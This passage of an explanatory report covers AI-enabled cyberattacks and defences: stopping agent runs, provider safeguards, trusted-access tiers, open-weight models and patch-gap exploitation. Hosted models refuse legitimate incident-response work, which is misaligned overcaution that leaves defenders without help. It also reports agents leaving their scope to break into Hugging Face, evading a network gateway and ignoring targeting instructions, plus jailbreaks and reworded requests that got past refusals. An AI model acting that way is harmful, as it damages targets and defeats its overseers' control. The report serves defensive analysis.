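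Someone also has to read the logs. Anthropic had a record of the January incident for months before anyone found it. A program can check each connection against the scope as the connection is made, which is much easier than working out what a model intended. For a larger investigation, the operator should have a suitable model ready on its own hardware, because hosted models may refuse the work, as they did for Hugging Face.

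Finally, the operator needs a way to stop everything. Shutting down the scaffold prevents new tool calls, but programs that the agent has already started may keep running. For a complete stop, the operator also closes the network, cancels the credentials and preserves the machines for investigation. Anything left on the target should be removed too, which is easier if the operator and the target's owner have agreed in advance who will do it.

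OpenAI's experience shows how long this can take without preparation. Responders began stopping the tests on 19 July. The next day they removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July they believed they had shut down every run that used a model from the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

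The operator should rehearse stopping an agent during a harmless task, then check for remaining programs, accounts and connections. At least one person on duty should be able to order a stop without asking permission. False alarms will sometimes waste a run. But at Hugging Face, the agents got from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours, so waiting until the next working day to decide could have done far more harm than a wasted run.

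### Signs that confinement is failing

Controls slow people down, so someone may turn them off. An operator who finds approval prompts switched off first needs to know whether another check has replaced them. Air and colleagues switched off the prompts in their self-copying tests, but only after isolating the machines. The same setting on an employee's computer could let an agent use everything the employee can reach. Prompts that someone approves within a second or two, hundreds of times a day, provide little more protection than no prompts.

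A more urgent sign is a connection that the network equipment records but the gateway's log does not, because the agent may have found a way around the gateway. The operator should stop the run even if the connection looks harmless, since the agent could use the same route for an attack. OpenAI's agents first used the software service to reach the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face's systems.

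Shared credentials make both problems harder to investigate. When several runs use the same credential, the operator can't tell from the log which run did what. Cancelling the credential also interrupts them all, so people may put it off. To check for sharing, the operator can cancel one run's credentials during a rehearsal and see whether any other run stops working.

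## Control access to hosted models

An operator can watch everything its own agent does, including the commands it runs and the machines it contacts. A company that provides a hosted model sees much less of a customer's agent, because the scaffold, tools and target are usually on computers the company can't inspect. It does see the requests sent to the model and the answers returned, and it can refuse a request or close an account.

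### What a provider can check along the way

A small model could run an attack and send a hosted model only the parts that are difficult for it. These might include explaining an error message, sorting a list of software versions or repairing a short program, all of which programmers routinely ask hosted models to do.

The provider first checks the account. OpenAI requires individuals who want its more permissive security features to pass a government ID check, and also considers signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update. Such checks make it harder to open many accounts or to return after a ban. But they don't show what a customer intends, and someone who steals an approved account also gets its access.

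A classifier, a separate program trained to recognise particular kinds of content, may then examine the request before the main model does. OpenAI warns customers that its systems may block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model. A classifier can recognise an explicit request for attack code, but not a request to repair a loop, which contains no sign of an attack.

The main model may also refuse, because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. It can use the whole conversation as context, so it is more likely than a single-request classifier to recognize an attack spread across one conversation. But many scaffolds start a new conversation for each job, so the model has no earlier requests to consider.

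A second classifier can examine the answer, which helps when a vague question produces working attack code. It does not help when the answer is harmless until someone combines it with other material, as in the experiments with combinations of safe models.

Providers monitor accounts by reviewing many requests from each one, often after the customer has received the answers. A provider that finds misuse can suspend the account, but the customer keeps the earlier answers. OpenAI had already disabled an account it linked to the attacker in the Hermes case, but that attacker was also using DeepSeek's service.

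Providers combine these layers so that one may catch what another misses, but layers that block the same requests add little to each other. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows this overlap. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits. The model completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the access given to approved defenders, which removes the screening around the model. The model's own trained refusals therefore stopped nearly all of these requests even without the screening.

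The requests in OpenAI's private test were openly offensive, so the figures don't apply to small, ordinary-looking requests. In Microsoft's experiments with small models, Russinovich and colleagues found dozens of other attack tasks that GPT-5.5 solved with its normal safeguards on.

### Why an account's history reveals more than one request

An ordinary-looking request is weak evidence of an attack, but several together can be strong evidence. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is four times as likely as another customer to send a certain kind of request. The first such request raises the odds that the account is an attacker's from about 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. If the requests are independent, each further one multiplies the odds by four.

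| Requests reviewed together | Chance that the account belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.16% |
| 4 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 8 | 87% |

A provider that judges each request separately is always in the situation shown in the first row, however many requests arrive. It can only block everyone who sends such a request or let them all through. If it reviews eight such requests together, it has good reason to investigate.

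This advantage depends on knowing which requests belong together. If the same eight requests come from four accounts that the provider can't link, or go to four companies, each account stays at 0.16%. Identity checks can help a provider link accounts that belong to the same person.

The example is also too favourable, because real requests are not independent. Someone who asks one question about stolen passwords is likely to ask more, perhaps because investigating thefts is their job. A penetration tester's entire history may resemble an attacker's, in which case a longer history won't distinguish them. They differ in whether the target's owner agreed to the test, which the requests alone can't prove.

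Even at 87%, about one in eight suspended accounts would belong to a lawful customer. A provider can reduce such mistakes by having a person review each flagged account before suspending it, but its staff would then read customers' private work. Security work is especially sensitive because it may include passwords, unpublished flaws and records of an intrusion.

The provider also has to keep the requests. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes safeguards for approved security workers, requires members to let Anthropic retain their data and, by default, to accept human review of automatic flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support that review, so most of its customers can't join the programme through it. Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that already have permission to use its strongest models without data retention. It also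 plans to let some organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

OpenAI faces the same trade-off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI may limit its more permissive models where it can't retain data, especially when customers reach them through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about who is using the model and why.

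Published cases show that monitoring can catch attackers, but not how often it does, because providers can report only the misuse they find. For example, Anthropic investigated the 2025 Claude Code campaign after the model's refusals had failed, but the group still broke into several organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's statement that attempted misuse is increasing, but better detection could account for some of that increase.

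### Project Glasswing

A provider can also withhold a model from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

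Members got a stronger model with fewer restrictions. A summary of the model's technical documentation, also titled *Project Glasswing*, describes classifiers that monitored members' requests for signs of misuse but did not block them. Anthropic was relying mainly on its choice of members to prevent misuse.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the project's first weeks. In a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094 (62%).

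Repairs were much slower. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, so the share should have risen later, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Finding flaws first helps defenders only if they can also repair them before attackers find them.

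These results are good evidence that restricted access helped defenders find flaws, but they don't show whether it kept attackers out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* relays an unconfirmed report that US officials suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which offered similar abilities to the public but blocked security work that could also serve an attacker. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first. They also let some harmful ones through. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) links the US government's June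 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to reports of a jailbreak of Fable 5's security safeguards.

Anthropic later found another way to widen access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that give customers the model's results without letting them prompt it. One of them, Claude Security, scans a company's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Users can't ask the scan to write an attack, but a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so Anthropic still has to make sure that customers scan only code they own. Fixed products are also less flexible, since a defender investigating an unusual intrusion can't put new questions to a tool that only scans code.

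### Who gets trusted access now

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks, in February 2026 and opened it to individuals early on. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who uses them. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers. Anthropic's verification programme has had three tiers since October.

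| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
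| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but generally not on the newest ones |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

The evidence Anthropic requires depends on the risk. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent client work. A company's internal team has to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

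Approved customers still face limits on what they can do. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to a customer's internal security work and requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model. It released GPT-6 Cyber to a few Daybreak Red customers in November.

Both companies have also made it harder to use a stolen account. Individual Daybreak users need a physical security key to keep their access. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace access keys at least every seven days and will stop allowing long-lived keys in Defense Access on 15 December. These measures don't stop an approved employee from misusing the model. Organisations vouch for many of their own security controls, so the checks depend partly on their honesty. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that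 vetting won't prevent all misuse.

Vetting mistakes matter most in the higher tiers. In the test of advanced attack requests, GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for approved users, completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its refusals. The test measured whether a model responded, not whether its attack worked. Once someone has access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, though, trained refusals offer little protection against such requests, so the provider has to rely mainly on vetting and monitoring.

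Strict vetting also shuts out some lawful defenders. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejecting an organisation, including the legal environment where it operates and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. Daybreak isn't available in every region. A hospital's security team could fail to qualify because of its location, even if nobody doubts its intentions.

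### When safeguards block defenders

To reconstruct what the attacking agents had done in the July intrusion, Hugging Face staff had to give a model large amounts of real attack commands and code. They first tried hosted models, which blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the providers.

The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers and used it to analyse the attack records in hours, a job they estimate would usually take days. Running it there also kept the attack data, including the credentials in it, inside the company. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, considers the refusals a more important lesson for security chiefs than the break-in.

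Hugging Face observed that its staff were bound by usage policies but the attacker was not. The attack came from an OpenAI test that ran without the usual safeguards, so it provides no evidence about how well safeguards stop a malicious customer. The incident is still strong evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that American companies have no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models do freely. His argument is persuasive for reading attack logs, which GLM-5.2 could do. It is weaker for writing difficult exploits, where the best closed models are still ahead and a refusal can deny an attacker help that no open-weight model offers. Hugging Face did not treat its experience as an argument against safeguards. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders need open models so that their tools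 don't refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. His company depends on open models, but the incident supports his point.

OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. OpenAI (2026) also encouraged other defenders to apply. In August it acknowledged that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and it now recommends Daybreak Blue for incident response. Anthropic's Defense Access also covers incident response and malware analysis. Both companies warn approved users that some permitted requests may still fail.

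Some defenders find these changes inadequate. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's terms partly support the complaint, because GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue.

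It is harder to determine how often safeguards block lawful work. OpenAI's 1.5% completion rate doesn't imply a 98.5% false-refusal rate, because attackers might send the same requests. One published example is a request for a program that accesses protected browser data on a Mac. A useful measurement would count how often safeguards block approved customers doing work known to be authorised, with separate results for tasks such as reading logs and writing exploits.

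Approval can also come too late to help during an attack. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is currently delaying Red Team decisions. A rejected applicant has to wait seven days to reapply. The attack on Hugging Face spread in less than 13 hours, so an organisation that expects to use a hosted model in an emergency should apply in advance and test the model on records from an old attack.

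An organisation should test its backup model on the same records. GLM-5.2 is too large for a single processor, so a small organisation may not be able to run it. One reader of Hugging Face's account asked whether Qwen3.6-27B would be good enough for this kind of analysis. The account doesn't include an answer, but an organisation with one suitable processor can test that model before needing it.

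## Reduce harm from models and attack tools that are already public

If OpenAI gives the wrong customer access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, it can close the account. Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It can still turn away customers of its own hosted service, but it cannot cut off anyone who runs their own copy.

### What a developer loses at release

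A developer that hosts its own model can learn from misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. When people run their own copies of an open-weight model, its developer doesn't see their requests, so it can't suspend those who misuse the model or learn from what they did.

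The developer also can't correct mistakes in copies that people have already downloaded. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both are closed models, so the companies can repair them on their own servers for every customer at once. The security company Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model, and reported the problem to Moonshot AI. Moonshot could publish a repaired version, but nobody would have to install it. People normally install security updates because the flaw could hurt them, but a jailbreak helps an attacker, who has a reason to keep the old version.

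Developers also can't recall a public model, even if it later proves more dangerous than it seemed at release. This can easily happen, because a test gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and someone may build a better scaffold a year later.

GLM-5.2 had few refusals to remove. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that it refused none of the offensive security tasks or sensitive biology tasks in its tests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the security test on it. GLM-5.2 might still refuse some requests outside the tests, because a model may treat a test task as legitimate research.

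Its successor, GLM-5.3, has safeguards, but they are weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64–100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published this through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times.

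Stronger refusals would help on Z.ai's own service but would do little to restrain someone who runs the weights privately. CAISI points out that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. A Hugging Face search for "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals someone has removed, returns more than 8,000 listings. Several listings may derive from the same original, so the number of distinct models is probably much smaller.

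### What a developer can do before release

Testing can prevent harm only if it finishes before release and the developer is willing to act on the result. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release on 16 June. By then CAISI could warn defenders, but it was too late to change what Z.ai had published. Z.ai published no safety framework for the model, so outsiders can't tell whether any test result would have led it to stop the release.

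Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks in August for additional safety testing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. This resembled a very short Project Glasswing, but repairs under Glasswing went so slowly that two weeks is unlikely to be enough time to fix much. The delay also didn't fix the weak safeguards that Fasano and colleagues later tested.

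A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In the best-known test, described in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove dangerous biology material. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and a scaffold with retrieval can put it there.

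Filtering is probably harder for cyberattacks, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming and defenders need most of the rest. According to Axios, Z.ai did the opposite of filtering and trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

### CyberStrikeAI before and after its withdrawal

Developers of attack tools face the same problem. CyberStrikeAI is an open-source penetration-testing program that connects language models to more than 100 security tools. A Chinese developer who uses the name Ed1s0nZ published it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in late 2025. On the project's front page, the developer told people to use it only on systems they owned or had permission to test.

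Attackers were using CyberStrikeAI within a few months. In February 2026, Amazon reported that someone had used Claude, DeepSeek and similar services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate security devices in 55 countries. The Hacker News' *Open-Source CyberStrikeAI Deployed in AI-Driven FortiGate Attacks Across 55 Countries* (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru traced CyberStrikeAI to an internet address that the attacker had used to scan for targets. This links the program to the campaign but doesn't show how many of the break-ins the attacker used it for. Team Cymru saw CyberStrikeAI running at 21 addresses between 20 January and 26 February.

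The security company ThreatBook announced on 30 September that it had bought CyberStrikeAI, according to its *News Releases*. It continued to maintain the free version, and on 16 October it launched RedAgents, a paid service that offers closed versions of several attack tools to verified companies.

Attackers continued to use CyberStrikeAI. In October, India's computer emergency response team warned that one group was using it alongside other AI tools against financial and cryptocurrency organisations. In November, the security company Kaspersky described attacks on educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. After getting in, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI to go from exploring a network to controlling all of its accounts and machines.

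ThreatBook withdrew the free version on 26 November, two days after the Swiss authorities announced that they had confirmed attacks with AI agents for the first time. It permanently removed the project from GitHub and similar sites, but by then GitHub users had made more than 1,300 forks, separate copies that their owners can change. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reported four days after the withdrawal that independent forks were still online.

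The withdrawal helped by ending official updates and forcing newcomers to choose among copies that could contain hidden malicious code. ThreatBook warned people to question the safety of the forks. But anyone who already had a working copy could keep using it. Even if GitHub removed 99% of 1,300 forks, 13 would remain, and an attacker needs only one. Many of the forks may never have been used, and the fork count leaves out copies on private computers.

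Attackers can also switch to another tool if one is withdrawn. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework* cites a count by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems. On 23 November, the foundation found more than 4,200 servers running tools of this kind. About 87% had ARTEX and 6%, or roughly 250, had CyberStrikeAI, so removing every copy of CyberStrikeAI would have left about 94% of the servers unaffected. Some of the servers belong to lawful testers rather than attackers.

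ThreatBook also has a commercial interest in the withdrawal, because its paid edition is now the only official one. Still, the paid edition lets it revoke a customer's access, which it couldn't do before. If Ed1s0nZ had started with such a service in 2025, there would have been no public forks, but small firms and independent researchers would not have had a free tool for testing their own systems.

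### What hosts and rental companies can do

Code hosts can search for malicious projects and ban the people who publish them. GitLab, another site for sharing code, banned 131 accounts in 2025 for distributing malware that it attributes to North Korean government groups. It found the projects through its own searches and user reports, and it could sometimes inspect private projects too. Projects built to infect the people who download them are relatively easy to ban because they have no lawful use. Deleting every fork of CyberStrikeAI, however, would also take the program away from authorised testers, so a host could start with forks that someone has changed to add ransomware or hide from security software.

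Model hosts such as Hugging Face could stop listing models without refusals, or require people to identify themselves before downloading one. Either step would mainly hinder casual users, because a skilled attacker can remove a model's refusals privately. It would also hinder defenders who need a model that reads attack code without refusing, as Hugging Face's investigators did in July.

Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can see every request, as OpenAI and Anthropic can on their own services. They seem to make little use of this. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM 5.3 through such services, including Z.ai's, to build attacks on a web browser, and no provider refused or blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but their requests otherwise looked like a real attacker's. Providers could at least screen requests with a separate classifier,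 such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that the French company Mistral released in July. It checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A classifier would not stop attackers who run GLM 5.3 privately, because they would leave it out.

Companies that rent out computers can check who their customers are and switch off a machine after a complaint. Lists like Shadowserver's could help them identify machines that run attack tools, and they could then ask the customers for proof of authorisation. But the companies are spread across many countries. Most of the servers Team Cymru found were in China, Singapore and Hong Kong, with others in the United States, Japan and Switzerland. An attacker with one suitable processor at home can also run a small model without renting a computer.

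Police operations against criminal services suggest that repeatedly removing attack tools may be worthwhile, even if the tools eventually return. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, notes that Bumblebee, a program that installs other malware, returned about five months after police disrupted it in May 2024. Two others returned within three and six months. But the security company Proofpoint found that such operations force criminals to spend time rebuilding and make them trust one another less.

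### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American ones.

Many companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counts 77 initial signatories, and many more organisations signed later. The signatories include Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI. They accept that a developer can't control its weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the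 ones attackers use. They also argue that more people can find and repair flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many of these companies build, host or use open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later that the company had never called for a ban. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release. He doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where making a dangerous virus might be quick but defending against it could take years. Anthropic sells closed models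 and would also gain from limits on its open competitors.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack, which is some evidence that public models help defenders. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers this an exaggeration, because a ransomware group can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

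Both may be right about different models. Attackers already have GLM-5.2, and nobody can take it back, so keeping defenders from using it would only hurt the defenders. This argument is much weaker for publishing the next, stronger model, which attackers don't have yet. For that model, a developer has to weigh the benefit to defenders against the benefit to attackers, which depends partly on how fast defenders can fix the vulnerabilities they find.

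Amodei's tests would at least require someone to ask the question before release. But he acknowledges that they would have to apply worldwide, including in China, to be effective. AISI and Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones on security work by only about four to seven months, so withholding a model may give only brief protection.

OpenAI defends open weights but also worries about them. In August, about three weeks after the letter, its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking abilities would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

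Uren thinks the argument about restricting models is already lost, and that governments should concentrate on making systems more secure. He describes an attacker in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of ten requests, and the attacker got those through by rewording them. Uren says the attacker could now do the same with a local model such as Qwen 3.6, but he gives no test of this, and no known attack confirms it. The case does show that safeguards on hosted models can fail against someone who isn't very skilled.

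### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to the companies that build on them. Models whose weights are public under a free and open licence are exempt from these two duties, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models that pose systemic risk, open or closed, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

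The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of training text. A model with 27 billion active parameters would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach the threshold (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 27 billion)). Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would need only about 16 trillion. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, an earlier generation than Qwen3.6, on 36 trillion tokens. Trained on that many tokens, a model the size of Kimi K3 would be well over the threshold, while one with 27 billion active parameters would be under it.

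The threshold is a reasonable way to find the most capable models before anyone has tested them. But it covers only one model's training, so it misses anything added later. Connecting a model to the 100 tools in CyberStrikeAI uses no training compute. Wei and colleagues improved a 32-billion-parameter model with less than $36 of computing. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the original training compute, but under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of that compute.

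The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and may consider the tools the model can access when doing so. But it has to classify each model separately, and anyone can build a new scaffold in a few days. It can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights are open, existing copies would stay in use. American rules cover open models even less. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber risk reviews of some closed frontier models but doesn't appear to include open ones.

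A rule based on measured capability would suit modular systems better, provided testers use good scaffolds and repeat the tests as the scaffolds improve. It would still affect only unreleased models from developers who obey it.

### Published fixes help attackers too

The owner of a targeted system can protect it regardless of which model an attacker uses, but often has less time to do so than before. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, they usually publish the new code before the update reaches users. During this delay, called the patch gap, anyone can locate the flaw by comparing the old and new code.

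*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, tested whether GLM 5.3 could exploit this gap in the Firefox browser. The model produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The test used only information that was public when each version came out. In each case, opening a web page in Firefox was enough to let the attacker get a file from the user's computer. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

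Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. A first-time attacker would therefore probably pay more than $1,000, but could reuse the set-up for later versions.

The six successes are also not entirely independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same second flaw, which was not public. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October, so future attacks should be harder. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing. GLM 5.3 is much too large for one processor, so the study doesn't show that a small model could do the same.

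Attackers are already using this approach. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes a system that Google found on an exposed server and reported on 17 November. The system compared versions of popular website software around the clock, worked out what each fix had repaired, and attacked sites that hadn't installed the fix, all without human approval. It used several language models, some of which ran on the attacker's own computers, where no provider could monitor them. The server also held data stolen from victims.

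A campaign in late August shows how little time owners may get to install security updates. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) cites a finding by the security company GreyNoise that one person used a few hundred agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack a program that schools and offices use to manage printers. The agents exploited two flaws announced four days earlier, so an organisation that took a week to install updates would have been too late. They went from an empty workspace to the first victim in less than four hours, and compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries. The agents also ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries, so even an attacker can't rely on a prompt to restrict which targets agents attack.

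Keeping source code private offers only partial protection. The source code for the core of Windows isn't public, but when Anthropic gave 21 fixes for it to Claude Mythos Preview, the model used them to build eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It also built eight attacks from 18 fixes for Firefox, whose source code is public.

Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they can distribute them, then release them quickly. But others can still find a flaw while its fix is private. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw before the fix was public, starting with only a rough idea of what it was about.

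How long users are exposed depends on both the developer and the owner. If an attack is ready two days after a fix becomes public, users are exposed from then until they install the update.

| Days from public fix to update | Days from update to installation | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 35 |
| 7 | 7 | 12 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

The owner can reduce the exposure from 35 days to six by installing updates within a day instead of a month. Only the developer can reduce most of the remaining exposure. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough.

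### What the owner of a target should do first

In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the Five Eyes, warned organisations that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. The agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) lists five actions for leaders: expose fewer systems, install updates faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, tighten control over accounts, and prepare for break-ins. The agencies acknowledge that none of this is new. They give no evidence for how much each action helps and don't say which matters most, but the known attacks give some indication.

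Taking unnecessary services off the internet is a good place to start, because it also protects against flaws that nobody has published. Ezra and Zhang describe two flaws in PHP, a language that most websites use, that leaked before a fix existed. Attack attempts reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix did, so no update schedule could have prevented them. The risk of a break-in grows with the number of exposed services. If each one independently has a 2% chance per year of letting an attacker in, an organisation with ten has an 18% chance of at least one break-in that year, and an organisation with three has about a 6% chance. The drawback is that staff may need a private connection to reach a system they used to open from anywhere.

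Services that have to stay reachable should require a login wherever possible. A login requirement stopped the DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied. But requiring a login doesn't help against a flaw in the login page itself, and it helps very little if the password is the manufacturer's default. The owner should also require a second proof of identity, such as a security key, and regularly remove accounts and permissions that nobody needs.

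The owner can then focus on quickly updating the services that are still exposed. Browsers and ordinary office computers can usually update themselves. Updates occasionally break things, so a hospital or power company may need to test them first, and some industrial systems may have to wait months for a maintenance period. The owner should keep those systems off the internet while they wait, along with any whose makers have stopped issuing updates.

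Model servers deserve a separate check because employees may have set them up without telling the security team. An open server gives an attacker free use of a model. The tools that Sysdig and Symantec caught were searching for such access. If the attacker takes control of the machine, it may also have enough processing power and memory to run a copy of the attacker's own model. The owner should allow requests only from the internal network or named accounts, and look for unexplained jumps in processor use.

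Some attacks will still get through, so the owner should decide in advance who may disconnect a system and practise disconnecting it. In the August campaign, 11 organisations were compromised within 26 seconds of the launch. No team can respond that fast, but one that isolates a machine within minutes may still keep the intruder from reaching the rest of the network.
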